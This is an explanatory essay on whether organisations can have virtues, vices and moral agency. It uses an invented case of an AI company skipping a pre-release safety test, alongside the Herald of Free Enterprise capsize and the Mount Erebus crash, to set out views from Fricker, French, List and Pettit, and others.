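# Can an Organisation Have a Good Character? Institutional Virtue, and Systemic and Individual Failure, at AI Companies

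## What does it mean to say that an organisation has a character?

An organisation's character is the set of lasting dispositions, good or bad, that people mean when they call a company honest, a police force racist or a ministry careless. Since the late 1970s philosophers have argued over whether such descriptions can be literally true of an organisation or are only shorthand for talking about the people in it. Investigators of accidents and scandals face a practical version of the question when they ask whether one person failed or whether the same thing would have happened with anyone else in the post. Both questions now come up about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because outsiders depend heavily on those companies' own tests and promises.

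A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the current limit of what such models can do. A model is the trained program that answers a user's questions or carries out tasks. The company's safety team is responsible for finding out what harm a model could do and reducing it. A safety framework is the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level.

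### The skipped test

In an invented case, a company says in its safety framework that before every release its staff will test how much the new model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The only engineer who runs that test is off sick in launch week, and nobody else runs it. The release manager has a form with forty boxes and ticks them all, including the one for the weapons test. The company releases the model. A month later a journalist finds out and reports that the company was negligent.

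The headline can mean three things. It can mean that particular people were negligent. The release manager, for example, may have known that nobody had run the test and ticked the box anyway in order to go home. It can also mean that a team was negligent. Perhaps the safety team noticed the gap at its meeting, but let the matter drop after somebody remarked that the last four models had passed. Or it can mean that the procedures were at fault, because the company had no rule on who takes over a test when the usual tester is ill, and its form had a box to tick but no space to record the result. The bare facts are consistent with all three, and more than one may be true.

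In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Miranda Fricker (2009) distinguishes between describing a group as a number of individuals, as a collective, and as a structure of procedures. The distinction applies to any group that works at least partly by rules, such as a jury, a committee or a government. A juror who says the jury was fair-minded is describing the jurors, either individually or together. If she adds that the jury is a just system, she is describing its procedures, whoever the jurors are. Fricker's example of negligence is a child protection service. A social worker may neglect a family, a team may fail to share information for which its members were jointly responsible, or the service may have no procedure for passing on cases when someone falls ill.

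Fricker thinks that calling procedures alone "negligent" is only a figure of speech, because procedures have no will and so cannot earn praise or blame. She compares them to a skeleton, and thinks an institution can literally have virtues or vices only when there are people at work in it. Calling a team negligent is more contentious. On a summative account, a group has a trait such as negligence only if most or enough of its members have it. On a non-summative account, which Fricker defends, a group can have a trait that is not the sum of its members' traits.

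Confusion between these meanings has had public consequences. In 1993 a white gang in London stabbed to death Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. Sir William Macpherson's 1999 report on the murder described the Metropolitan Police as institutionally racist. The force's Commissioner had warned that officers and the public would take the phrase to mean that most officers were racists. Macpherson had defined it as a collective failure to give people a proper service because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, which could appear in processes as well as attitudes. Fricker points out that this charge could be true regardless of how many officers were personally racist.

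### Organisations, dispositions and virtues

Sociologists use "institution" broadly enough to cover the family and the English language. Kirby (2021), in *An ‘Institution-First’ Conception of Public Integrity*, uses it more narrowly to mean an organisation, in which people hold defined roles and work under internal rules, lines of authority and procedures for making decisions. Because the roles are separate from the people who hold them, an organisation can outlast all its members.

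Besides its written rules, an institution has a culture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes as the informal attitudes, values and norms within it. An example is the unwritten rule that one sticks by one's mates whatever happens, which may govern much of what people do. In the invented company, the forty-box form is part of the formal structure, and a habit of ticking the last ten boxes unread on the night before a launch would be part of the culture.

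A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in the circumstances that trigger it. Kirby defines an institution's disposition as how it will tend to act in relevant circumstances, given its current internal composition. Dispositions can therefore go unseen. A company that tends to drop tests when a launch is near has that tendency even when no launch is near and its staff run every test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as an excellent, well-entrenched trait of character that shapes what a person notices, wants and feels as well as what they do. On this view, a person's reasons matter too, so someone who deals honestly only for fear of being caught lacks the virtue of honesty. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (Kidd, 2021) defines vices as stable and objectionable dispositions of character, such as cruelty, dogmatism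 and untruthfulness.

Some virtues depend on motive more than others. Kindness depends on attitude, so a gift made purely for show is not kind. Vigilance is closer to a skill. A night watch that reliably spots whoever approaches is vigilant even if the soldiers are only following their training. Fricker suggests that philosophers need not choose between a motive-based and a skill-based conception of virtue, since each suits a different kind of virtue. She counts kindness, compassion and generosity as motive-based, and vigilance and justice as skill-based. She also counts honesty as skill-based, which fits poorly with the encyclopedia's account of the honest person. The disagreement matters for companies because outsiders can usually check what a company did more easily than why it did it.

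Vices divide in a similar way. Kidd imagines two government departments that both keep publishing inaccurate and incomplete information about their work. In the first, the computer systems are out of date, staff communicate badly and there are no guidelines on what counts as accurate. In the second, a newly elected party wants to hide embarrassing figures. A reader of the reports could not tell the departments apart, but Kidd classes the first department's failings as vices of performance and the second's as vices of motive. People who count bad performance as enough will find institutional vice more often, since they need only a steady record of bad results. Requiring a bad motive yields fewer cases but allows the harsher criticism that the second department was hostile to the truth. The skipped test would look just as different if the company's chief executive had preferred no result on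 file before the launch.

The closest technical term for an organisation's character is "ethos", which Fricker introduced in later work and Kidd adopts. It covers the motives and values that people in the institution hold collectively, and the procedures through which they regularly act on them. An ethos lasts over time and would still show itself if circumstances were somewhat different, so it is hard to infer from a single event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone from one action, or even a series of similar actions, without knowing the person's reasons. The same caution applies to vices and to companies, so one skipped test is weak evidence of a negligent character.

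An organisation's character is integrated if its dispositions fit together and hold across its units, over time and under pressure. This includes what *An Institutional Conception of Public Integrity* calls the capacity to withstand shocks. An integrated character is not necessarily good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* gives the example of a used-car seller who is wholeheartedly devoted to getting the highest price and lies without inner conflict.

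### Reliability, trust and trustworthiness

An alarm clock that rings at seven every morning is reliable. If it breaks, its owner may be annoyed, but nobody has betrayed him. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers accept some such distinction, though they disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Suppose a hospital buys the AI company's model because the company has promised to test every model for dangerous abilities. The hospital's managers are trusting the company, and they could reasonably feel let down if they learned of the skipped test. Trust is also usually limited to particular matters. The same managers might trust the company to run its tests but not trust it with patients' records.

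Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the property that makes the attitude well placed. Trustworthiness takes competence as well as willingness, so a company that sincerely means to test its models but does not know how is not trustworthy in that respect. On Katherine Hawley's account, being trustworthy in some matter requires only acting in line with one's commitments there, whatever the motive. Suppose a company has promised to run the weapons test, and delays its launch by a week to do so when the engineer falls ill. By this standard it is trustworthy about testing, even if its managers were thinking only of lawsuits. Kirby builds his account of institutions on the same idea. Other philosophers require a better motive, such as goodwill or moral integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports their view with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff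 reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

Reliability alone deserves no moral credit. In *Trust and Institutions*, published in Practical Ethics, Roger Crisp gives the example of the Great Train Robbers, who turned up as agreed for the robbery in August 1963. He calls this "descriptive" reliability and suspects that some large institutions that advertise their reliability as a virtue have only this kind. An AI company that never misses a launch date is reliable in the same sense, but it may have skipped tests to meet its deadlines.

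### Individual lapses and systemic failures

An individual lapse is a failure best explained by what one person did, where others in the same position would probably have acted differently. A systemic failure is best explained by rules, incentives, resources or shared habits, so it would probably recur with other people in the same posts. *Promote a just culture*, guidance from the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the British regulator of nurses, uses the same comparison. It advises employers to ask, as one of several tests that investigators use, whether someone with similar experience and qualifications would have acted in the same way. If so, wider problems are likely.

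Systemic and individual failure do not correspond exactly to Fricker's three aspects. A systemic failure may come from the procedures or from a team's shared habits. If a company hires careless people throughout, a careful person would have avoided each lapse, but the lapses keep happening. The explanation then lies in how the company recruits and whom it promotes, which is again a matter of rules and incentives.

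One event can be both an individual and a systemic failure. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. The assistant bosun, who should have been closing the doors, was asleep in his cabin. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found him, the captain and the chief officer seriously negligent. Sheen also found the owners at fault and described a "disease of sloppiness" that ran through the management from top to bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*. The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise* adds that the inquiry blamed the assistant bosun less than it blamed his supervisors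 and the company's culture. His failure to close the doors was the immediate cause, but a better-run company would have made it much harder for one crewman's mistake to sink the ship.

### Blame, trust and repair

Who deserves the blame depends on where the fault lay. If the release manager knew that the box was false and most managers would have stopped the launch, a reprimand is fair. If nearly anyone with that form and that deadline would have ticked it, punishing this manager is close to arbitrary, and more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the form and set the date. It may also fall on the company itself, if a company is the kind of thing that can bear blame. *It is time to talk about people* summarises the psychologist James Reason's contrast between a person approach, which blames the individual closest to the error, and a system approach, which looks at all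 the contributing factors. According to *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, Reason warned that blaming individuals is easier and more satisfying, and that it separates the unsafe act from its context, so the conditions that led one person into error remain for the next.

The rules of health services in England favour the system approach. NHS England's *Safety culture* states that incidents which harm patients are usually signs of systemic problems and that action against a single person is rarely appropriate. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) still leaves room for individual fault. Managers may use it only after a review of the incident has begun to raise concerns about someone's actions, and its first step is to check that they have fully considered the wider system. This preference comes from experience in hospitals, which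 does not settle whether it suits a software company.

The answer also affects how far the hospital can trust the company's other tests. If the release manager had simply lied, the hospital could keep relying on those tests once the manager had left. A missing rule on cover for sick staff is worse for the hospital, because every other test with a single tester has the same weakness. If the safety team let the matter drop because earlier models had passed, the hospital has reason to doubt any test that the team regards as a formality.

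Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. If the release manager lapsed, the company can retrain or dismiss them. If a rule was missing, the company needs to add a second trained tester and a form that no one can complete without entering the result. Neither measure does much about a team that has stopped taking the test seriously, because the same people will run the test and fill in the new form.

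## Can an organisation be a moral agent?

A moral agent can judge what it ought to do, act on that judgement and answer for the result. People can sue companies, but philosophers disagree about whether a company itself can deserve moral blame, beyond the blame its members deserve.

The question is most pressing when nobody seems to be at fault. In 1979 an Air New Zealand aircraft flying from Auckland to Antarctica hit Mount Erebus, killing everyone on board. The airline had changed the route in the autopilot, and no one had told the pilot. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, explains that airlines at the time usually passed on such changes by word of mouth shortly before take-off, and that no single employee had the job of doing it. Investigators held neither the staff on duty nor the designers of this informal system responsible.

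In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) calls such a shortfall a "responsibility gap". His own example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, where the courts found nobody legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. But he warns that a gap does not prove that companies can bear blame, because there may be some harms for which no one is responsible. If an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures people and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, it would be silly to blame the crowd. Anyone who wants to blame the airline therefore has to explain how it differs from the crowd in a way that makes it a fit target for blame.

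### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can be a moral agent. He held that someone is accountable for an event only if they brought it about by doing something intentionally. He then borrowed Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have several true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. For example, a man who intentionally switches on a light may, by the same movement, unintentionally alert a burglar. To show that a company acts intentionally, French needed a true description of what its employees do under which the company, and not just the employees, intends it.

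He found this in what he called the corporate internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is the chart of posts and levels that sets out who may decide what. The other is the rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. Some are procedural, such as a rule that the board decides by majority vote, and others come from the company's settled policy.

French's example was the oil company Gulf's decision on whether to join a uranium cartel. Junior staff write reports, forecasts and legal opinions. As these papers move up the organisation chart, each writer's private reasons matter less. Three executives then vote. Under Gulf's rules, their voting is also Gulf making a decision, so both descriptions of the event are true. If the decision carries out established policy, Gulf has acted for a reason of its own. Even if one executive voted yes only to please a colleague,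 Gulf's reason would still be the one in its policy. French concluded that Gulf joined the cartel intentionally and that companies are full members of the moral community.

French's account suits deliberate decisions better than neglect. In the invented case of the skipped weapons test, company policy required the test and the release manager violated it by falsely ticking the test as done, so the company did not intend to skip it. French addressed this difficulty in a 1984 paper on the Mount Erebus crash. He proposed that if a company learns it has caused harm and fails to change how it works, it becomes responsible for the original harm as if it had intended it. On that principle, Air New Zealand would have been to blame for the crash if it had kept passing on route changes by word of mouth.

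John Danley, an early critic, objected that a company's official structure does not show how it really makes decisions. For example, the company's chart would not show that staff habitually tick the last ten boxes without reading them. Kirby still follows French in identifying an institution's intentions with its policies, and rejects the rival view, which Fricker shares, that members must first make a joint commitment. French's last step, from intention to moral agency, is harder to defend. A cat stalking a bird acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it wicked, so being able to intend things is not enough to make a company a moral agent.

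### The committee that overrules its own majority

A sceptic can also say that French only relabelled what the executives did. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make an argument that does not depend on labels. They show that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

Suppose an AI company has a release committee of three. The committee has to decide whether the new model has a dangerous capability (P) and whether the safeguards against misuse are inadequate (Q). The company's rule is to delay the release if and only if both are true.

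| | P: dangerous capability? | Q: safeguards inadequate? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority positions contradict each other. Most members accept each ground for a delay, and most accept the rule that the two grounds together require one, yet most reject the delay.

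Whatever order it votes in, the committee has to go against most of its members on at least one question, as long as it answers all three and keeps its rule. The rule leaves only four consistent sets of answers. If the committee accepts both P and Q, it must delay, against the wishes of B and C. The other three sets reject P, Q or both, and a majority accepts each of these.

It therefore needs a procedure for deciding which majority to overrule. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on P and Q, and the rule then determines the decision. The committee delays the release even though two of its three members oppose the delay. It could instead vote only on the delay, in which case it would release the model. But then it would either have no official view on P and Q or have to reject the majority view on one of them, and it would struggle to explain to a regulator why it released the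 model.

Other groups that decide on connected questions like these face the same problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, treat all the questions alike and still always produce complete and consistent judgements. Majority voting on each question can produce inconsistent judgements. The premise-based procedure avoids this but treats the questions differently, because members don't vote on the delay itself.

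In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma. The committee might settle P in March and Q in May, publish both findings, and consider the release in June. If it follows the majority on the release, it contradicts its published findings. A committee that did this often could not pursue a policy, and outsiders could not rely on what it told them. Pettit concludes that such groups must impose the "discipline of reason" on their collective views, and not just rely on each member to be consistent. Groups that do so, he concludes, are intentional subjects in their own right.

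So nobody can work out the committee's judgement on a question from its members' opinions on that question alone. Suppose that for the next model, A accepts both P and Q, while B and C reject both. The members again oppose a delay by two to one, but this time the premise-based procedure leads to release. The committee's judgement still depends on its members' views, but it depends on their views about all the questions taken together, and on the procedure.

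A group can even reach a verdict that none of its members believes. In an example that List uses, a court of three judges may find a defendant liable only if he did the act, the contract forbade it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based verdict is "liable", although each judge thinks the defendant is not liable. If only those who support an outcome are responsible for it, no judge is responsible for this verdict.

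Members can also exploit the procedure. If B wants the release badly enough, B can vote against P while believing it. P then fails, the model is released, and the minutes record that it has no dangerous capability, although two of the three members believe it has one. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object to the formal argument more broadly. They dispute both that List and Pettit's axioms describe how groups reach judgements and that groups ought to obey them. Even if the axioms hold, a spreadsheet could combine the three votes in the same way without having a mind. The voting argument shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but it takes further argument to show that a group is the kind of thing one can blame.

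### When a group is fit for blame

List starts with agency. He defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are and states setting goals, and that acts on both. Even a thermostat meets this standard, and companies meet it easily. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit and its beliefs about the market. List argues that if the best explanations of what a firm does require such beliefs and goals, that is a good but not conclusive reason to think the firm has them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had called all such talk metaphorical. In his example, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law is a way of saying that most workers are. List thinks this may well be right about a social class, which has no procedures for making decisions, but wrong about a company.

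Responsibility takes more than agency. List and Pettit set three conditions for it in 2011. In List's later version, the group must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and let those judgements guide it. It must have the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to that information. It must also have the freedom and control that the choice requires. List treats these conditions as jointly sufficient and applies them to people too.

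A company meets the condition about moral judgement if its procedures let people raise ethical objections that can change its decisions. The release committee meets this condition, since its rule exists to prevent harm. The condition about information would not excuse the company that skipped its weapons test, because it could have run the test and found out. Control is harder to establish, and the critics focus on it.

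If these conditions were the only test, a company could escape blame by stripping every moral consideration out of its procedures, because it would then stop being a moral agent. List proposes making fitness for responsibility a condition of the licence to operate. A powerful organisation in a high-stakes business would have to show that it has procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. He writes that if the owners of the Herald of Free Enterprise really fell short of the conditions, they should never have had permission to run a ferry.

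### Do only people intend and act?

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. On his view, an agent is responsible for an act when it forms the intention and carries it out with a body it directly controls, as a woman does when she raises her arm. When Gulf joins a cartel, the executives form their own intentions and sign with their own hands. The act therefore began with them if they acted knowingly and freely, or with whoever deceived or forced them, but not with Gulf. In 2003 Velasquez added that a company has "intentions" only in the sense that a dry lawn is thirsty. Such talk may help to predict what will happen, but it does not describe a state of mind.

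He also thought the mistake was dangerous, because people who are content to blame the company may let the guilty individuals go unpunished, and penalising the company hurts employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

David Rönnegard argues in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) that a company would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires even if it had real intentions, because it acts only through people who choose whether to carry out its decisions. If a release committee decides to delay a model, the delay happens only if an engineer decides to hold the model back, and the engineer can refuse. A person who decides to raise an arm does not depend on anyone else's decision.

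Stephanie Collins replies to the point about bodies by treating members as material parts of an organisation, much as wheels are parts of a motorcycle. On this view, when staff act in their roles, their hands are the company's hands. Rönnegard can answer that staff, unlike wheels, decide whether to move.

Kendy Hess looks at the priorities employees act on. An engineer who privately thinks the weapons test is a waste of time may still run it carefully because the company is committed to it, and so may the next engineer. The priorities that explain this conduct belong to the company in the sense that they shape what its staff do at work, even if none of them personally shares those priorities. Velasquez would rightly say that each engineer still chose to go along, which makes each answerable for that choice, but this does not explain why engineers with different opinions all did the same thing.

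List judges control by asking what made the difference to the outcome. Suppose a board has resolved to launch a model and would replace any manager who refused. The board's resolution then explains the launch, and the manager's consent explains very little. If the board would instead have dropped the launch at the manager's first objection, the manager made the difference. The critics' view fits the second case better than the first. Rönnegard is right that every employee can refuse, but this has little force where the board would replace anyone who refused and launch anyway.

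Treating an organisation as a moral agent does not excuse the individuals in it, although Velasquez feared it would. List holds that people can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them or for designing the organisation that made them. If nine directors approve a reckless launch by seven votes to two, each of the seven might claim to have made no difference, because none could have stopped it alone. List rejects this excuse. He suggests that a contribution counts if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Five votes were enough to carry the motion, and each of the seven votes belongs to a set of five in which it was needed, so all seven directors contributed by this test.

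Velasquez's worry about innocent people is harder to answer. List would punish companies with fines and restrictions on their operations, but the people who ultimately pay a company's fine may include some who did nothing wrong.

### Anger at something that feels nothing

A company might satisfy all of List's conditions and still have no experiences. Baddorf thinks this would rule out one kind of blame. He uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds, each tied to certain feelings. Someone is responsible in the sense of "attributability" if it makes sense to admire or disdain their character, and in the sense of "answerability" if it makes sense to be pleased or disappointed by their judgement. They are responsible in the sense of "accountability" if they are a fitting target for gratitude, or for the kind of anger people feel when slighted, which makes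 them want the offender to realise what they have done.

A hospital that learns of the skipped weapons test could have all these reactions to the AI company. It could despise the company as careless, think that launching was a poor decision, and be angry at the way the company had treated it. Baddorf accepts the disdain and the disappointment. He argues that the anger is out of place when its target is the company itself:

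1. If organisations are not capable of consciousness, they do not have minds.
2. If they do not have minds, they cannot be accountable.
3. Organisations are not capable of consciousness.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the conscious thing. Few philosophers dispute the third premise. Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested that some groups are probably conscious if materialism is true, but he does not commit himself to materialism. Baddorf adds that if companies could feel pain, people would have reason not to hurt them, but nobody treats companies that way. List agrees that there is nothing it is like to be a company. He argues that consciousness in brains appears to depend on massive internal feedback of a kind that organisations lack. He infers that companies have no rights based on their own moral status, only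 rights that serve people's interests, but he does not think they need feelings to be responsible.

The first premise is more contentious. Baddorf supports it with work by Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, who hold that conscious states are mental in their own right and that other states count as mental only through their connection with conscious ones. Baddorf allows that a company's states can be about things derivatively. A safety policy is about weapons, much as a road sign is about a bend, because conscious people write and read it. Overgaard and Salice (2019) go further in *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis*. They argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to bring its content to mind in a conscious judgement. If groups are not conscious, they have no beliefs, and List's account of agency would apply to companies only in a loose sense of "belief".

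Hess and Gunnar Björnsson reply that what matters about guilt is its function. A person who feels guilty recognises that they have wronged someone, takes that into account in later decisions and tries to make amends. A company can do the same through its procedures, as when a complaint reaches the board, the board accepts that the company was at fault, and the company compensates the victim and changes its rules. If the purpose of anger is to make offenders recognise what they have done, a company that responds this way has recognised it. Baddorf's defenders can say that this is only outward remorse. But the hospital may want nothing more from the company, and it would get less from an individual who felt dreadful and changed nothing.

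Collins accepts that blame requires moral self-awareness that includes feeling, and locates that feeling in the organisation's members. If members are parts of the organisation, then a company's own awareness can occur in a chief executive who feels guilty on its behalf while acting in that role. But the guilt already belongs to the executive. Collins needs a reason to count it as the company's as well, because a person's feelings do not usually also belong to whatever that person is part of.

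*What it might be like to be a group agent* argues against the third premise and defends group consciousness, partly so that groups can still be held accountable. Group consciousness is a lot to accept just to keep one form of anger. Baddorf's conclusion also rules out less than it may first appear to, since he still allows disdain, criticism of a company's judgement and anger at the people in it.

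### If organisations are not full moral agents

Legal liability does not depend on whether an organisation can be a moral agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Joel Feinberg's classification of collective responsibility, which begins with group liability without fault. An employer may have to pay for damage that an employee did at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is justified because the victim needs compensation and the employer is well placed to provide it, which is true whether or not the employer has a mind. List similarly justifies a company's power to own property, hire staff and make contracts by that power's usefulness to people.

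Organisations can also be open to moral criticism even if they have no minds. Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, deny that groups have minds but think that people can sensibly admire or disdain anything with a good or bad character, including an organisation. They point out that someone may feel horror on discovering that they work for a morally diabolical group, but would not feel the same about working within a system that merely happens to have equally bad effects.

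Sceptics about corporate agency can also hold that someone must repair a bad structure. In a doctoral thesis, Salviato denies that corporations are autonomous moral agents and divides responsibility among individuals instead. Some are responsible because they took part directly in the wrongdoing, and others have a "structural responsibility" tied to the way the corporation is set up. In the invented company, structural responsibility falls on whoever can rewrite the forty-box form and train a second tester. That may be a manager who joined after the launch. She is not to blame for the test that nobody ran, but she will share the blame for the next missed test if she leaves the form as it is.

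## Can an organisation have virtues that its members lack?

On the simple summative account, an organisation cannot have virtues that its members lack, because an honest company is just one in which most people are honest. This account does not assume a group mind, and it is often right. Someone who says that buyers of Swedish cars care about safety means only that most of those buyers do. The account has difficulty explaining cases where people behave differently inside a group than outside it.

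### The closed-minded committee

The best-known counterexample comes from Reza Lahroodi's *Collective Epistemic Virtues* (2007). A church committee is closed-minded about gay rights, although every member is generally open-minded on the subject. The members become closed-minded when they meet as a committee, perhaps because each wants the others to think he or she follows the church's line, or because they fear powerful people outside the committee.

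Fricker agrees this refutes the simple account, but thinks a slightly more careful version survives. Its defender can say that the members were closed-minded during the meeting, even if that was out of character, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of theirs. The same reply works for a football team of uncompetitive people who badly want to win once they are on the pitch.

She therefore offers a different example, which relies on what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls "practical identities", the roles in which a person makes decisions, such as parent, professional or committee member. An amateur dramatics society takes over the town hall every Thursday evening and fills all the parking spaces. Someone on its committee who lives nearby might privately not mind if the society closed, but as a committee member is committed to working wholeheartedly for its survival.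 The other committee members may be in the same position. The committee then cares deeply about the society even if none of its members privately does. Unlike the church committee's members, who merely gave way to pressure, these members know that their role obliges them to put the society first.

### Joint commitment

Fricker builds her own account on Margaret Gilbert's work on "plural subjects". People form a plural subject when each openly shows that they are willing to pursue some goal together with the others, and all of them know this. They can then hold each other to pursuing it. For example, if two people set out on a walk together and one jumps on a passing bus, the other is entitled to an explanation.

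On Fricker's account, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good end and reliably achieve it, over a suitable length of time and in a suitable range of situations. A motive-based virtue such as kindness also requires them to commit to the end because it is good, but a skill-based virtue such as vigilance does not. Suppose a team of scientists agrees to repeat its experiments as a check. If one of them doesn't do their part, the others can demand an explanation. A team that regularly keeps such commitments is diligent, even if its members are careless in their private lives. A group can have a vice because it jointly commits to a bad end, as when a research team commits to presenting its findings as proven even if that means falsifying the data. It can also have a vice because it fails to commit to a good end, as when a night watch plays cards and dozes off because it never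 committed to staying alert.

Lahroodi doubted that joint commitment could explain virtue, because people know when they are committing to something but can have a virtue without knowing it. A modest person may even have to be unaware of being modest. Fricker replies that the members need to know what they have committed to, but not that it is a virtue or that they are good at it. Soldiers keeping a vigilant watch, for example, may think they are only doing their job.

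Joint commitment also seems to require everyone to take part, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain how a group can have a virtue that most of its members lack. Fricker therefore allows for what she calls passengers. On an appointments committee, for example, a few members may care strongly about equal opportunities and agree to press for them. The others would not have bothered by themselves, but go along for broadly the right reasons. If the committee then reliably treats candidates equally, it has the virtue, although the passengers deserve less credit than the members who took the lead. Fricker even allows that a committee made up entirely of passengers can have the virtue, if the institution has thorough procedures for equal opportunities and accepting them comes with the job.

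A stowaway does not even go along with the group's commitment. If the appointments committee has one, strictly speaking the committee lacks the virtue, and only the members who share the commitment have it. By the same rule, an officer who refuses to join in the racist nicknames and jokes of a police canteen is not part of the group that has the vice, and so is not to blame for it. Refusing may take courage. A company with five thousand employees will almost always have some stowaways, so the rule has the odd consequence that the company as a whole could hardly ever be honest or dishonest. Fricker's account fits committees and small teams better than large organisations.

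A group can also produce a good result without having the corresponding virtue. Fricker imagines a jury whose members' prejudices happen to cancel out, so that it reaches a fair verdict although no juror has said or done anything fair-minded. She says this jury lacks the virtue of fairness. A virtuous agent acts well because of a good motive or skill, and nothing in this jury was sensitive to what fairness required. She says such groups have at most a shadow version of a virtue, for which they deserve no praise.

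### Doing more than the job requires

Anita Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, objects that Fricker makes institutional virtue too easy to attain. A court exists to judge cases without prejudice, so members who jointly commit to setting prejudice aside have committed only to doing what courts are for. Institutions, unlike people, are created to carry out particular duties. A person who does her duty has therefore achieved something, but if doing their duty made institutions virtuous, every institution that worked would be virtuous, and calling one virtuous would mean only that it worked.

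Konzelmann Ziv concludes that a virtuous institution must be able to do good beyond its duties (supererogatory action). Her example is the Fukushima fire brigade's bravery in facing radioactive contamination. Joint commitment explains such conduct poorly, because people who have jointly committed to something may rebuke anyone who drops out, but nobody deserves blame for declining to do more than their duty. She also finds it implausible that the brigade could consist of cowards who are brave only as firefighters. A role defines people's duty, but whether they go beyond it depends on their own character.

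She therefore wants a brigade's bravery to grow out of the bravery of its firefighters without being a simple total. She takes her model from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who described in the 1970s how a group can reach a consensus. Each person gives a weight to everyone's judgement, including their own, according to how much they respect it. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions from the round before:

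*A*ⱼ(next round) = *w*ⱼ₁*A*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ⱼₙ*A*ₙ

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the current opinions, and *w*ⱼ₁ is the weight that person j gives to person 1.

In Lehrer's illustration, George and Mary divide a sum of money between two charities. Suppose they have £100, and George would give £80 to the first charity while Mary would give it £20. George gives his own judgement a weight of 0.7 and Mary's 0.3, while Mary gives her own 0.6 and George's 0.4. After one round of averaging, George favours £62 (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) and Mary £44 (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20). After a second round, George favours £56.60 and Mary £51.20, and if they keep going they both settle at about £54.29. Neither of them started with that figure, but it comes entirely from their opinions and their respect for each other. It is closer to George's starting figure because Mary gives him more weight than he gives her.

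On Konzelmann Ziv's account, firefighters weigh each other's reliability in a similar way through years of working together. Their conduct and these assessments gradually combine into a trait of the brigade, which can lead it to do more than its duty when something extraordinary happens. This explains how a group's character can develop and survive changes of staff. It is less clear why the trait should be good, since the same process would produce a reckless brigade if the most respected firefighters were reckless.

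Her starting point can also be questioned. T. Ryan Byerly and Meghan Byerly reply in *Collective Virtue* (2016) that institutions can exist without doing what they were created to do, so doing it is not automatic. They add that conduct may count as virtuous because it is hard for institutions in general, even if it is easy for a particular one. A court that judges fairly while the government threatens its judges is only doing its job, but most people would think it deserved some praise.

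### A disposition instead of a commitment

The Byerlys' basic definition is that a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue in appropriate circumstances. When two theories explain the data equally well, for example, a cautious research team tends to accept the one that claims less. Some philosophers think a group's dispositions must ultimately come from its members. The Byerlys offer them a second definition, on which a group has a virtue to the extent that its members are disposed, as members, to behave in the ways characteristic of it.

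The Byerlys see several advantages over Fricker's account. People can commit to being careful and then show no interest in it, so a commitment is not yet a character trait. Virtues also come in degrees, whereas people have either made a commitment or they haven't. Fricker could answer that some groups are more reliable than others, but the Byerlys think that how cautious a team is today depends on what it is like today, not on what it does next year.

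They also remove reliability from the definition, because people often explain a team's reliability by its character. If "cautious" partly means that the team reliably avoids errors, then saying that it avoids errors because it is cautious explains very little. A disposition can also exist without ever showing. If a magician casts a protective spell every time a fragile glass falls, the glass never breaks, but it is still fragile. An organisation could likewise have a good disposition that something always blocks. That may be true, but a trait defined this way is of little use to outsiders, who mostly have only the organisation's record to go on.

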